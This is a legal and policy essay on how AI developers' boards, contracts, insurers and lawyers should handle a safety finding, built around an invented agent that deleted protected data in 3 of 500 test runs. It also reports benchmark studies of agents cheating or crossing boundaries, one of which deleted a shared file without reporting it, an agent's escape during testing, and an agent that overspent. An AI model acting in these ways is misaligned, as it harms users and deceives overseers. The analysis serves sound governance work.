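| What happened | In 3 of 500 test runs, the agent deleted data that testers had told it to keep. In one of them, it repeated the instruction first. We don't know why. |
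| How sure we are | Our best estimate of the failure rate is 0.6%, but 0.12% to 1.74% is plausible. The changed model then completed 300 runs without a deletion. Even if the change did nothing, we would see that about one time in six. |
| Who could be harmed | Customers will run about a million tasks a month. If the change did nothing and we add no safeguard, we expect 6,000 wrongful deletions a month, costing customers about $3 million. A deletion at a clinic could injure a patient. |
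| Our obligations | We promised not to release an agent with this record unless the head of safety finds in writing that new safeguards make the risk acceptable. The general counsel does not think we have to report the deletions under SB 53. |
| Options | A: Release with a confirmation step, but not to clinics. This costs $400,000 a month and leaves about 1,200 deletions (plausibly 240 to 3,480). B: Wait three weeks for 3,000 more test runs. C: Release without the step, which would break our promise. |
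| Recommendation | Option A. The head of safety has signed the finding. We will turn off the agent's ability to delete if wrongful deletions exceed 0.2% of tasks. |
| Dissent | The lead tester prefers B. We estimated that the step stops 80% of deletions from a two-day trial with our own staff. Customers may start clicking "yes" without reading. If the step stops only half, 3,000 deletions a month will remain. Her full objection is attached. |
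| Follow-up | The head of product will audit 20,000 tasks a week and report the results to the committee every fortnight until April. |

If the directors question the lead tester and then choose option A, a Delaware court would almost certainly defer to that decision, even if the agent later destroyed something valuable. They would be about as well protected legally if they chose B. Option C is different because the directors would be knowingly breaking a promise, which could deceive customers even if SB 53 doesn't cover it.

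Leaving out the dissent is riskier than including it. A plaintiff could quote it, which is why the head of product may want it removed, but in the first Boeing case, employees' warnings that never reached the board helped show that the board had no working system. The dissent also improves the recommendation by explaining why the company should audit real use and what result would show that the lead tester was right. At a failure rate of 0.6%, wrongful deletions would exceed the 0.2% limit if the confirmation step stopped fewer than two-thirds of them.

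### OpenAI's safety committee

A frontier developer's structure can give its directors duties that Delaware law doesn't impose. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public benefit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change in return for several commitments from OpenAI. California set these out in a memorandum of understanding and Delaware in a statement of no objection.

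On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's safety and security committee can require safeguards or stop the release of a model, even if the model is below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's framework. This power would matter for worrying findings below a formal threshold, like Anthropic's on Mythos 5.

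The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. At the time of the change, all the other nonprofit directors sat on both boards. OpenAI committed to having, within a year, at least two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, who don't sit on the company's board. That would still leave few people to challenge a release that the company's board supports.

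Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group reviews test results and makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he appoints decides whether to release a model. The board's committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it, so the committee depends on hearing about a problem early enough. The power to stop a release wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which began in internal testing. The committee would have had to demand stronger safeguards during the tests, but if California's allegations are right, staff had ignored or missed the warning signs.

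### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. According to Fortune's report on the October 2026 filing, one share held through a company owned by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

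Ordinary shareholders therefore can't vote out directors they think are too cautious, which could make it easier for the board to delay a profitable model, but they can't vote out careless directors either. The trust can replace directors, but unlike OpenAI's committee, it can't directly stop a release. The company can amend the trust's powers, so outsiders need to read the current terms before relying on them.

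Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's scaling policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided whether a model needed stronger safeguards. If they thought it didn't, they had to send their decision, the supporting report and any feedback from staff to the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. This is a sensible rule for any developer, because directors hear about disagreements even if no manager passes them on.

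Public benefit status requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This duty is fairly easy to meet under Delaware law, which accepts an informed balancing decision by directors with no conflict of interest if any sensible person could approve it. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure by such directors to balance properly doesn't count as bad faith. OpenAI's commitment is stricter because it removes shareholders' profits from safety decisions.

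Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic priced its stock at $83 a share in November 2026, so $2 million would buy about 24,000 shares at that price. A pension fund could easily meet that condition, but an injured user who owns no stock couldn't bring this suit.

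### Whose losses count

In the first Boeing case, Zurn acknowledged that the main victims were the people who died and their families, but the lawsuit concerned what she called "another set of victims", Boeing and its shareholders.

The Caremark duty therefore protects outsiders only to the extent that harming them also harms the company. If the agent destroys an online shop's order book and the contract limits the developer's liability to a month's fees, the developer loses almost nothing, and its shareholders have little to sue over. The developer's losses are also limited by its assets, which are $5 billion in Ramakrishnan's example of a $200 billion catastrophe. A settlement the size of Meta's would equal less than 0.1% of that harm.

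Two legal rules give the public limited protection through directors' duties. Directors may not knowingly let their company break the law, even if doing so is profitable, so a statute that protects the public also limits what directors may approve. If a catastrophe makes the developer insolvent, any money recovered from its directors can go to creditors, who may include the victims.

Outsiders can sometimes sue a director for the director's own carelessness. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a resident of a California housing complex installed outdoor lights after a burglary. The owners' association told her to disconnect them, and an intruder attacked her that night. California's Supreme Court let her sue the association's directors personally because she alleged that they knew of the danger and took part in the decision. The Raine family has named Sam Altman as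 a defendant alongside OpenAI, alleging that he overruled staff who wanted more testing. A director who received a vague report would be much harder to sue this way than one who read the lead tester's objection and voted to ignore it.

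## Writing safety findings into contracts and insurance

If the directors choose option A, the developer will sell the agent with the confirmation step switched on and keep it out of clinics. Its customer contracts must include both conditions. The developer will probably want insurance too, because it expects about 1,200 wrongful deletions a month even with the step on.

A contract can decide which party bears a loss, but it doesn't bind anyone else. Suppose a clinic buys the agent despite the ban and promises to pay any claims that follow. If the agent deletes an allergy record and a patient is harmed, the patient can still sue the developer. The developer can then seek repayment from the clinic, but will recover the loss only if the clinic has the money.

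In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), a new car's steering failed and the crash injured the buyer's wife. The sales contract limited the manufacturer's responsibility to replacing faulty parts. New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to enforce that limit against the buyer, and it let his wife claim for her injuries although she had signed nothing. The EU's Product Liability Directive also stops producers from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person.

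Contracts matter much more to the online shop. A business often can't recover purely financial losses under tort law, so if the agent destroys the shop's order book, the shop's compensation will depend mainly on the contract terms it accepted.

### Describing the test and promising a result

In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI promised that its services would "conform in all material respects with the Documentation" and otherwise supplied them "as is". Under a warranty like that, a buyer needs to know what the documentation contains. The buyer can argue that a wrongful deletion breaks the warranty if the documentation states that the agent obeys instructions to keep data. If it reports only a test result, the buyer has no claim unless the developer misreported the test.

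The developer can safely warrant a statement such as "In 500 clean-up jobs, with the confirmation step off, version 4 of the agent deleted protected data 3 times." A buyer should want that statement because it reveals the fault, but should also want a separate promise about how the agent will perform.

Buyers sometimes point to a system card instead. These cards can be revised, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log, so a contract that relies on one should give its date and attach a copy. The product's label also matters. For anything offered as a beta, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, exclude any warranty that customers' content will be "secure or not lost or damaged". A developer that called the deleting agent a beta could use the same wording to avoid any promise about deletions.

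### An acceptance test that a good agent can pass

A cautious buyer might refuse to pay until the agent completes 300 runs without a deletion, to show that its failure rate is below 1%. The test protects the buyer, because an agent that failed 1% of the time would seldom pass. But an agent with a true failure rate of 0.6% would pass only about 16% of the time, so the supplier would probably lose the sale even though the agent meets the buyer's requirement.

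The buyer can fix this by testing a larger sample and allowing some failures. Manufacturers have bought and sold batches of goods this way for most of a century. The table gives the chance that an agent passes each test. The last column assumes that the agent's confirmation step is on and stops 80% of wrongful deletions.

| Acceptance test | True rate 1% | True rate 0.6% | True rate 0.12% |
|---|---|---|---|
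| 300 runs, no deletions | 5% | 16% | 70% |
| 1,000 runs, at most 4 deletions | 3% | 28% | 99% |
| 3,000 runs, at most 20 deletions | 3% | 73% | Almost 100% |
| 5,000 runs, at most 38 deletions | 5% | 94% | Almost 100% |

All four tests protect the buyer about equally against an agent that fails in 1% of runs, but they differ in how often a decent product fails the test through bad luck. The number of runs the parties need depends on how far the product's failure rate is from the limit. Telling a 0.6% rate from a 1% rate takes thousands of runs, but 1,000 are plenty with the confirmation step on. Even if customers click "yes" without reading and the step stops only half of the deletions, the agent would pass the 1,000-run test about 82% of the time.

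At ten cents a job, 1,000 runs cost $100. Writing 1,000 different jobs costs far more, so the contract should stop the supplier from repeating a few jobs many times. It should also limit retests. A workable clause might read:

> The supplier will run the version named in the order on 1,000 different clean-up jobs, which the buyer will choose at random after the supplier has finalized the version. The confirmation step will be on, and the buyer's staff will respond to its prompts. The agent passes if it deletes protected data in no more than 4 runs. Partial deletions count, as do deletions that a backup later reverses. The supplier may retest once, on new jobs, after explaining in writing what it changed.

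### Why the contract has to name the test

The parties may prefer to use a third party's test. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave on its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes crossing boundaries as well as fooling the scoring system. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example similar to the invented case. An agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

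OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Models from the same supplier also differed widely. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. If a contract lets the supplier swap one of its models for another, the buyer's risk could therefore change severalfold.

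If a contract allowed cheating in at most 5% of runs, Opus 5.5 would seem to meet the limit with a measured rate of 4.1%. But the confidence interval is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the true rate could be above 5%. The parties would have to agree whether the limit applies to the measured rate or the top of the interval. A good score on cheating also doesn't guarantee a good score on anything else. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

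Other researchers have reported very different rates of cheating because they counted different things. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on a set of hacking tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of passing runs under ordinary instructions. He cites earlier audits that found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. Stern warnings in the prompt cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, so the contract should also specify the instructions the agent receives.

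The contract should also specify the detection method. NIST warns that its counts reflect what its current tool detected and aren't an absolute measure of any model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to find cheating and treats the results as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases. If a payment depends on whether an agent failed 4 times or 5, someone both sides trust should read the disputed logs.

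Buyers should also ask who pays the tester. Faisal reports that Gray Swan funds its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but sells private evaluations to developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, and OpenAI's models took the first four places. Nothing suggests that these ties affected the scores, but a supplier that lost a contract because of the scores would bring them up.

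### Use restrictions, updates and audits

The developer can forbid medical use in its contracts to keep the agent out of clinics. OpenAI's terms similarly exclude diagnosing or treating any health condition from the intended uses of its services. Such a clause gives the developer a claim against a clinic that ignores it and grounds to close the account. It protects the developer much less against an injured patient's claim if the developer could see that clinics were using the agent and did nothing. A developer that runs the model on its own servers should therefore check how customers use it, at least when an account's name includes "clinic".

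An acceptance test covers only the version tested. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI had to notify customers of an update that "materially reduces the Services functionality", and customers then had five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that made an agent more prone to delete files might not reduce its functionality, and so might not require notice. The customer should ask for notice of every new version, a repeat of the acceptance test, and the right to stay on the old version for perhaps 90 days.

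Buyers also need to hear about problems that the developer finds later. A buyer can ask for notice of a serious safety finding within ten days, or no later than the developer tells a regulator. But once the buyer knows that an agent deletes protected data, it will look careless if it keeps using the agent without backups. It may also be unable to warn anyone else, because the developer will usually mark the finding as confidential. The clause should let the buyer tell its own customers what they need to know to protect themselves.

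Audit rights in standard terms tend to concern security. OpenAI offered to supply its latest independent security audit once a year on request, but a security auditor checks things like access controls and wouldn't normally count deletions. Public buyers in Europe can start from broader model clauses for buying AI, published by a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission. The version for high-risk systems includes audit rights. The clauses leave acceptance, payment and liability to the main contract, so a city council that copied them would still have to write its own acceptance test.

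### Indemnities and caps

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability. OpenAI will cover business customers if a third party claims that a model's output infringes the third party's intellectual property, unless, for example, the customer ignored safety features OpenAI provided. Google Cloud and Anthropic announced similar promises about copyright in 2023. This kind of indemnity would not compensate a shop whose agent deleted the shop's files. In the May 2025 agreement, the customer also indemnified OpenAI against third parties' claims over any application the customer built on OpenAI's services.

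Agents have made this division of risk more important. Under a new clause in OpenAI's terms on agents, which ConductAtlas dates to 30 September 2026, users are "responsible for actions they take" and must supervise them in proportion to what could go wrong. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. Under terms like OpenAI's, he would struggle to pass that loss to the supplier. A business with more bargaining power could insist that the software include a spending limit and that the supplier be responsible for any payment above it.

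Most supplier contracts also cap how much a customer can recover. In the May 2025 agreement, the cap was the amount the customer had paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months, and ConductAtlas recorded the same limit a year later. A shop that pays $1,000 a month could recover at most $12,000. That covers a typical $500 deletion, but not an order book that costs $200,000 to rebuild. The agreement also excluded lost profits, so the shop would probably get nothing for the sales it missed during the rebuild.

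The cap didn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so a safety finding could greatly increase the damages a customer recovers. If the developer had known about the three deletions, told nobody, and sold the agent without the confirmation step, the shop could plausibly argue that the cap didn't apply. California law supports part of that argument regardless of the contract's terms. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that a company can't use a contract to limit damages for wilful injury, though it can still limit them for an ordinary breach of contract. Few such arguments over OpenAI's terms will reach a court, because the agreement requires private arbitration of disputes.

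### Agreements with outside evaluators

An outside evaluator needs its own contract because it can't work under ordinary customer terms. OpenAI's agreement prohibited customers from bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations", which is what a red-teamer tries to do. It also required written permission for any public statement about the relationship.

The contract should first specify which snapshot the evaluator will receive, whether the safeguards will be on, and whether the evaluator can read the agent's logs. It should also give the evaluator enough time. Suppose the agent forgets instructions only after ten hours of work, and the developer gives the evaluator 20 copies for three days. Each copy can finish seven runs, for a total of 140. Even if none of them fails, the evaluator can rule out only failure rates above about 2%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 20 copies about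 nine weeks, so the evaluator should ask for more copies before it signs.

Publication causes the most disagreement. Anthropic, for example, could have vetoed publication of METR's October review. By contrast, developers who sign the EU's code of practice and give independent evaluators access under it normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Another compromise is to keep the models anonymous, as the organisers did during a month-long contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with UK AISI, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times. Anonymity may persuade more developers to take part, but buyers can't use anonymous results to choose a supplier. It seems better to set a fixed delay, let the developer remove only details that would help an attacker, and visibly mark each removal.

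A developer that dislikes an outside evaluator's findings can retaliate without suing, by refusing access to its next model. SB 53's special protection covers a developer's own safety staff, so an outside evaluator has to negotiate protection in its contract. The contract could require payment in advance and guarantee access to the next two models unless the evaluator breaks the rules. In 2024, hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to ban or sue people who test their models in good faith. Such a promise binds only the company that makes it, so if an agent escapes during a test and attacks another firm's servers, as OpenAI's did with Hugging Face, that firm can still sue whoever was careless. The agreement should therefore also assign responsibility for keeping the test contained.

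Evaluators can also be liable for reassuring results. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal of approval, and a California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligently endorsing them. An evaluator that called a model "safe for use in clinics" after 140 test runs without a failure would take a similar risk. It would do better to report the number of runs without calling the model safe.

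### Partners with a say over the release

Large investors and cloud providers sometimes want a say in whether a developer releases a model. OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review important releases. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before the board reviewed it. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it.

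In December 2025 First County Bank, as executor for Suzanne Adams, sued OpenAI, Sam Altman, Microsoft and others in San Francisco (Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*). Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her, aged 83, and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The bank alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o through the joint board despite knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short.

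If that is true, Microsoft's right to review the model also gave it knowledge of the danger. American courts can hold a company liable for carelessly carrying out a safety task it took on for someone else, for example if others relied on it to do the job. The bank would still have to prove that Microsoft had taken on such a task and that a proper review would have changed what happened to Adams. Microsoft could answer that it was protecting its own products and investment, and that OpenAI remained responsible for ChatGPT.

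The partners' contract should therefore state what a joint board is for, which test results it receives, how long it has to read them, and whether a "no" blocks the release or only delays it. A partner that can veto a release needs to see the full results and know which tests the developer skipped. A partner that only wants early notice should make sure nobody describes its silence as approval. An indemnity can settle which partner finally pays, but Adams's estate can pursue both.

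### How insurers use a finding

An insurer asked to cover the deleting agent would probably start with the same 500 runs. Suppose the developer wants cover for injuries and hasn't yet excluded clinics. With the confirmation step on, the developer expects 14,400 wrongful deletions a year. If one in 10,000 contributes to a $5 million injury, the insurer should expect claims of about $7.2 million a year. Applying the interval around the test result gives a range of $1.4 million to $20.9 million.

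An insurer that aims to pay out 60% of its premiums would charge about $12 million at the best estimate and $35 million at the top of the range. It would charge closer to the higher figure until the developer ran more tests. It could also exclude medical use, which would remove much of the expected cost, and require the developer to keep the confirmation step on. A deductible of $50,000 per claim would leave the developer to pay the ordinary $500 losses, which it can budget for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists these methods among the ways insurers limit losses, along with monitoring and coaching policyholders.

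The developer has to be honest about the three deletions when it applies for insurance. Under California law, an insurer can cancel a policy from the start if the policyholder concealed an important fact, even unintentionally. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel a customer's cyber policy after a ransomware attack because the customer had overstated its use of multi-factor login, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. A compliance officer should also read the notice clause, since many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. Some of these policies let the company report a worrying finding during that time and stay covered if a claim follows years later.

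Older policies often don't mention AI, so insurers and policyholders argue about what they cover. Insurers have begun to settle the question by excluding AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses to general business policies that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. The industry's main supplier of policy forms drafted the clauses, which are optional, and one version excludes only claims such as defamation. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion for policies covering directors and professional mistakes. A company can therefore lose its cover for AI at an ordinary renewal even if no one has looked at its safety record.

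Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that can pay out when a model performs much worse than it did in its initial tests. Such a policy for the deleting agent would need the same details as the acceptance clause, because a payout would depend on comparing two test results.

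### Whether insurers could make developers safer

Insurance can also make people careless because someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. He cites insurers that enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but also others that underpriced risks to win business or encouraged box-ticking.

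Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than the customer. The victims of an escaped cyberweapon can't punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere, as customers can when a supplier's agent loses their files. He thinks insurance has considerable potential in frontier AI, because developers are racing for market share and may lack the assets to pay for a disaster, but he doesn't expect the market to realise that potential on its own. He wants lawmakers to require cover for catastrophic risks only, preferably from a specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in this conclusion, though he states that it didn't fund the research.

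Ramakrishnan's hypothetical figures illustrate why lawmakers might have to intervene. Under strict liability, his developer with $5 billion in assets would adopt only the basic safety regime, because upgrading to the advanced one would cost $15 million more than it saved. An insurer that priced the risk accurately would lower the premium for a developer that upgraded, adding to the saving. With $3 billion of cover on top of the developer's own assets, that discount would be worth $15 million, just enough to justify the upgrade. The comprehensive regime would require $32.5 billion of cover.

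Real cover is far smaller. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. On Ramakrishnan's numbers, $300 million of cover would produce a discount of $1.5 million. An insurer could require the advanced regime as a condition of cover, but the developer can go without cover while insurance is voluntary.

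The same report said that OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by its policyholder. Trout would not let developers meet a legal requirement with a captive that insures only its owner. Such a captive does not spread the risk to anyone else, and its managers have little reason to demand more testing than the owner wants to pay for.

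## Keeping records that a court may read

By the time the agent goes on sale, the three deletions appear in the testers' summary, the committee paper, the customer contract and the insurance application. Engineers have probably mentioned them in dozens of chat messages too. If a customer sues, the developer will have to hand over most of these records in discovery, with legal advice the main exception.

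### What privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. A company claiming the privilege must prove that it applies, and can lose it by showing the advice to outsiders.

Privilege protects the advice but not the underlying facts. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), a drug company's lawyers sent managers questionnaires about payments to foreign officials. The Supreme Court let the company withhold the answers from tax investigators, who remained free to ask the managers what had happened.

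The developer can therefore withhold the general counsel's memo on whether SB 53 requires a report. It can't withhold the three logs by attaching them to that memo, and the lead tester would have to answer questions about what she saw. It could black out the line in the committee paper that gives the general counsel's view on SB 53, but it might lose the right to withhold that line if someone later sends the whole paper to an insurer.

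Calling something privileged doesn't make it so, as law professor David Levine explains in the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). Privilege may also not cover what staff tell a chatbot about their legal concerns. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, partly because Claude isn't a lawyer.

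EU law gives companies less protection. In *Akzo Nobel v. Commission* (2010), the Court of Justice held that in a competition investigation the Commission could read emails between a manager and the company's in-house lawyer. Only advice from independent lawyers qualified in Europe was privileged. A developer should assume that the Commission will take the same view when it enforces the AI Act.

### When the company has to stop deleting

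A company may normally delete old files on a regular schedule until it reasonably expects a lawsuit or an investigation. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), which covers electronic information that a company should have kept "in the anticipation or conduct of litigation". If the company lost the information through a lack of reasonable care and nobody can restore or replace it, the judge can order steps to repair the harm to the other side. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the information, the judge can tell jurors to presume that the information was unfavourable to the company, or even decide the case against it.

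The duty to preserve records can start earlier than a company expects. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a bank employee filed a formal discrimination complaint in August 2001. The judge held that the bank should have been keeping relevant emails since April, when her colleagues already feared that she would sue. One sign was that they had started labelling emails about her as privileged, although they weren't writing to a lawyer.

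The three deletions probably don't trigger the duty to preserve records by themselves, because they happened in a test and harmed nobody. A clinic's report of an injured patient would trigger it, even before any lawyer wrote to the company, and so would a government demand for documents, like those the FTC sent to Anthropic and OpenAI in October. The general counsel should then issue a legal hold, which is a written order to stop deleting anything relevant. At a frontier developer, the hold has to cover emails and also the model snapshot, prompts, safeguard settings and scoring software, which an expert would need to rerun the three jobs.

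Record-keeping also has to cover chat. Google let employees' messages disappear after 24 hours unless the employees chose to keep them, even after Epic Games sued the company. In 2023 the judge told jurors they could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google's case.

### Four chats about research on teenagers

The most useful recent guidance on what lawyers may do with unwelcome research comes from a dispute over four Meta documents. The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under the District's consumer protection law, over harm to teenagers. Meta handed over documents, and in 2025 the District pointed out that four of them seemed to contain legal advice. Meta took them back and claimed privilege, and the District asked the court to order Meta to return them.

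The documents are chats between Meta researchers, dated November 2022 to July 2023. By then Meta already faced a large group of federal lawsuits on the same subject. Judge Yvonne Williams read the chats privately and described them in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In two of them, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those passages. The third was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned legal advice on a presentation for executives about harmful content that teenagers see.

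Williams rejected some of the District's arguments. In 2021 a senior Meta executive had publicly denied that the company commissioned research and then buried it, and the District argued that this denial waived Meta's privilege over advice on the subject. Williams disagreed because the executive had not revealed any legal advice or spoken to gain an advantage in the lawsuit.

But Williams accepted that the crime-fraud exception applied. Privilege does not cover communications in which a client uses a lawyer's help to further a crime or fraud, and in the District the exception extends to other misconduct that undermines a fair trial. On 23 October 2025 she found probable cause to believe that Meta had followed its lawyers' advice to "obfuscate" its liability. She noted that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research while Meta was being sued. Probable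 cause is a fairly low standard, and she added in a footnote that she had not decided whether Meta had done anything wrong. Meta replied that these were routine discussions and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

In early January, Williams refused to reconsider the order and accused Meta of "sleight of hand" in how it now described the chats (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*).

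### Two California courts disagree

A week later, Peter Kang, a federal magistrate judge in California, reached the opposite result on the same four documents. He agreed that privilege doesn't protect a lawyer's advice to destroy evidence, or to change it so that nobody can recover the original. But he found that this had not happened.

Berman goes through the findings one document at a time. The first two chats were about changing the proposal for a study called MYST. Staff discussed new wording but did not use it, and Meta had already produced seven versions of the study. The third chat was about redesigning the same study. The fourth was the most awkward for Meta because staff had changed their slides after hearing from the lawyers, but the company still had the originals. Kang ordered Meta to hand over the earlier versions, which would let the plaintiffs see every change. He warned that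 his reasoning would not hold if those versions turned out not to exist.

The two judges also applied different law. Federal courts in California require proof that the exception more likely than not applies, a higher standard than probable cause. And Kang considered sworn statements from Meta's employees, which Williams had declined to do.

On 15 January a Los Angeles court also refused to apply the exception. It held that privilege covers a lawyer's advice on what to research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, provided that nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. The plaintiffs could tell jurors about the research, and about Meta's failure to publish it, but not about any legal advice behind those decisions.

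Meta asked the District's appeals court to overrule Williams. Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, supported Meta in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). They argued that almost any advice on reducing legal risk makes a company's liability harder to prove, so a ban on "obfuscating" would remove privilege from ordinary legal work. For example, lawyers routinely tell staff not to present one person's guess as the company's conclusion or write "this is negligence" in their notes. The groups also objected to a second reason Williams had given in January, that the chats were direct evidence of consumer fraud. A message can be evidence of a fraud without helping anyone commit it. The groups warned that companies will ask for less advice if they can't predict what will stay confidential.

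On 16 July 2026 the appeal court declined to intervene, which it would have done only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the view that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The decision leaves Williams's order in place without endorsing her reasoning. A fuller appeal is now unlikely because Meta agreed in August to a settlement with 51 states and territories worth $12.1 billion, or $17.1 billion if its competitors accept similar terms. *In Largest Big Tech Settlement Ever* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026) reprints the District attorney general's statement that the deal resolves the District's suit.

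The business groups are right that "obfuscate" is too vague a test, but their examples don't quite fit the chats. Telling a researcher to mark a guess as a guess makes a document more accurate, whereas removing a passage because investigators might use it makes the document less informative. The Californian test is clearer, but it works well only when the other side learns that earlier versions exist. Meta had not produced the original slides until the chats drew attention to them. The test also doesn't cover a study that lawyers persuade a company not to run, since there is no earlier version to keep.

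### When a lawyer gives business advice

A company can also lose this kind of dispute without a suggestion of misconduct if the judge decides that the lawyer wasn't giving legal advice. On 21 August 2026, during the federal trial of the states' claims, Meta tried to stop a former researcher, Jason Sattizahn, from testifying that in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to exclude all of that testimony. She said that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are "business advice" and not protected, the Daily Journal reports. She did protect one document containing only a lawyer's legal opinion, and she doubted that Sattizahn's virtual reality work was relevant.

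She also gave a hypothetical example in which a lawyer's privileged message leads a researcher to turn report "A" into report "A1". The message may stay secret, but the researcher can still tell the jury what was in A.

The settlement ended the trial five days later, so no appeals court reviewed her remarks. They are hard to reconcile with the Los Angeles ruling, and Gonzalez Rogers acknowledged that California's state courts apply a different standard. Federal courts in her region look at the main purpose of each communication. For a frontier developer, her view threatens privilege more than the crime-fraud exception does, because it could apply to sensible comments in the margin of a test report.

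Applied to the deletions, the rulings suggest roughly the following.

| What the lawyer does | What a plaintiff can probably get |
|---|---|
| Writes a memo on whether the deletions break a published promise | The test results, but not the memo |
| Asks the tester to replace "negligent" with a description of what happened | Both drafts, and in some courts the request too |
| Advises the company not to publish the result | The result, and the fact that the company didn't publish it |
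| Tells the tester to delete the three logs | The instruction, and possibly a penalty for the loss of the logs |

### What the juries heard

Two juries reached verdicts against Meta in March 2026. One of them, in New Mexico, ordered it on 24 March to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Instagram and Facebook (MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026)). Internal research matters in a case like this because the state has to show that what the company told the public differed from what its staff knew. The jury found that Meta had hidden the full extent of the harm to young people's mental health, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*.

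On 6 August the judge in that case added $567 million, bringing the total to $942 million. He ruled that Meta was a public nuisance, and the money will fund state programmes (Moon, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*, 2026). In October, Meta was ordered to pay $25 billion in a separate New Mexico case about privacy and content moderation on Facebook (AP, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

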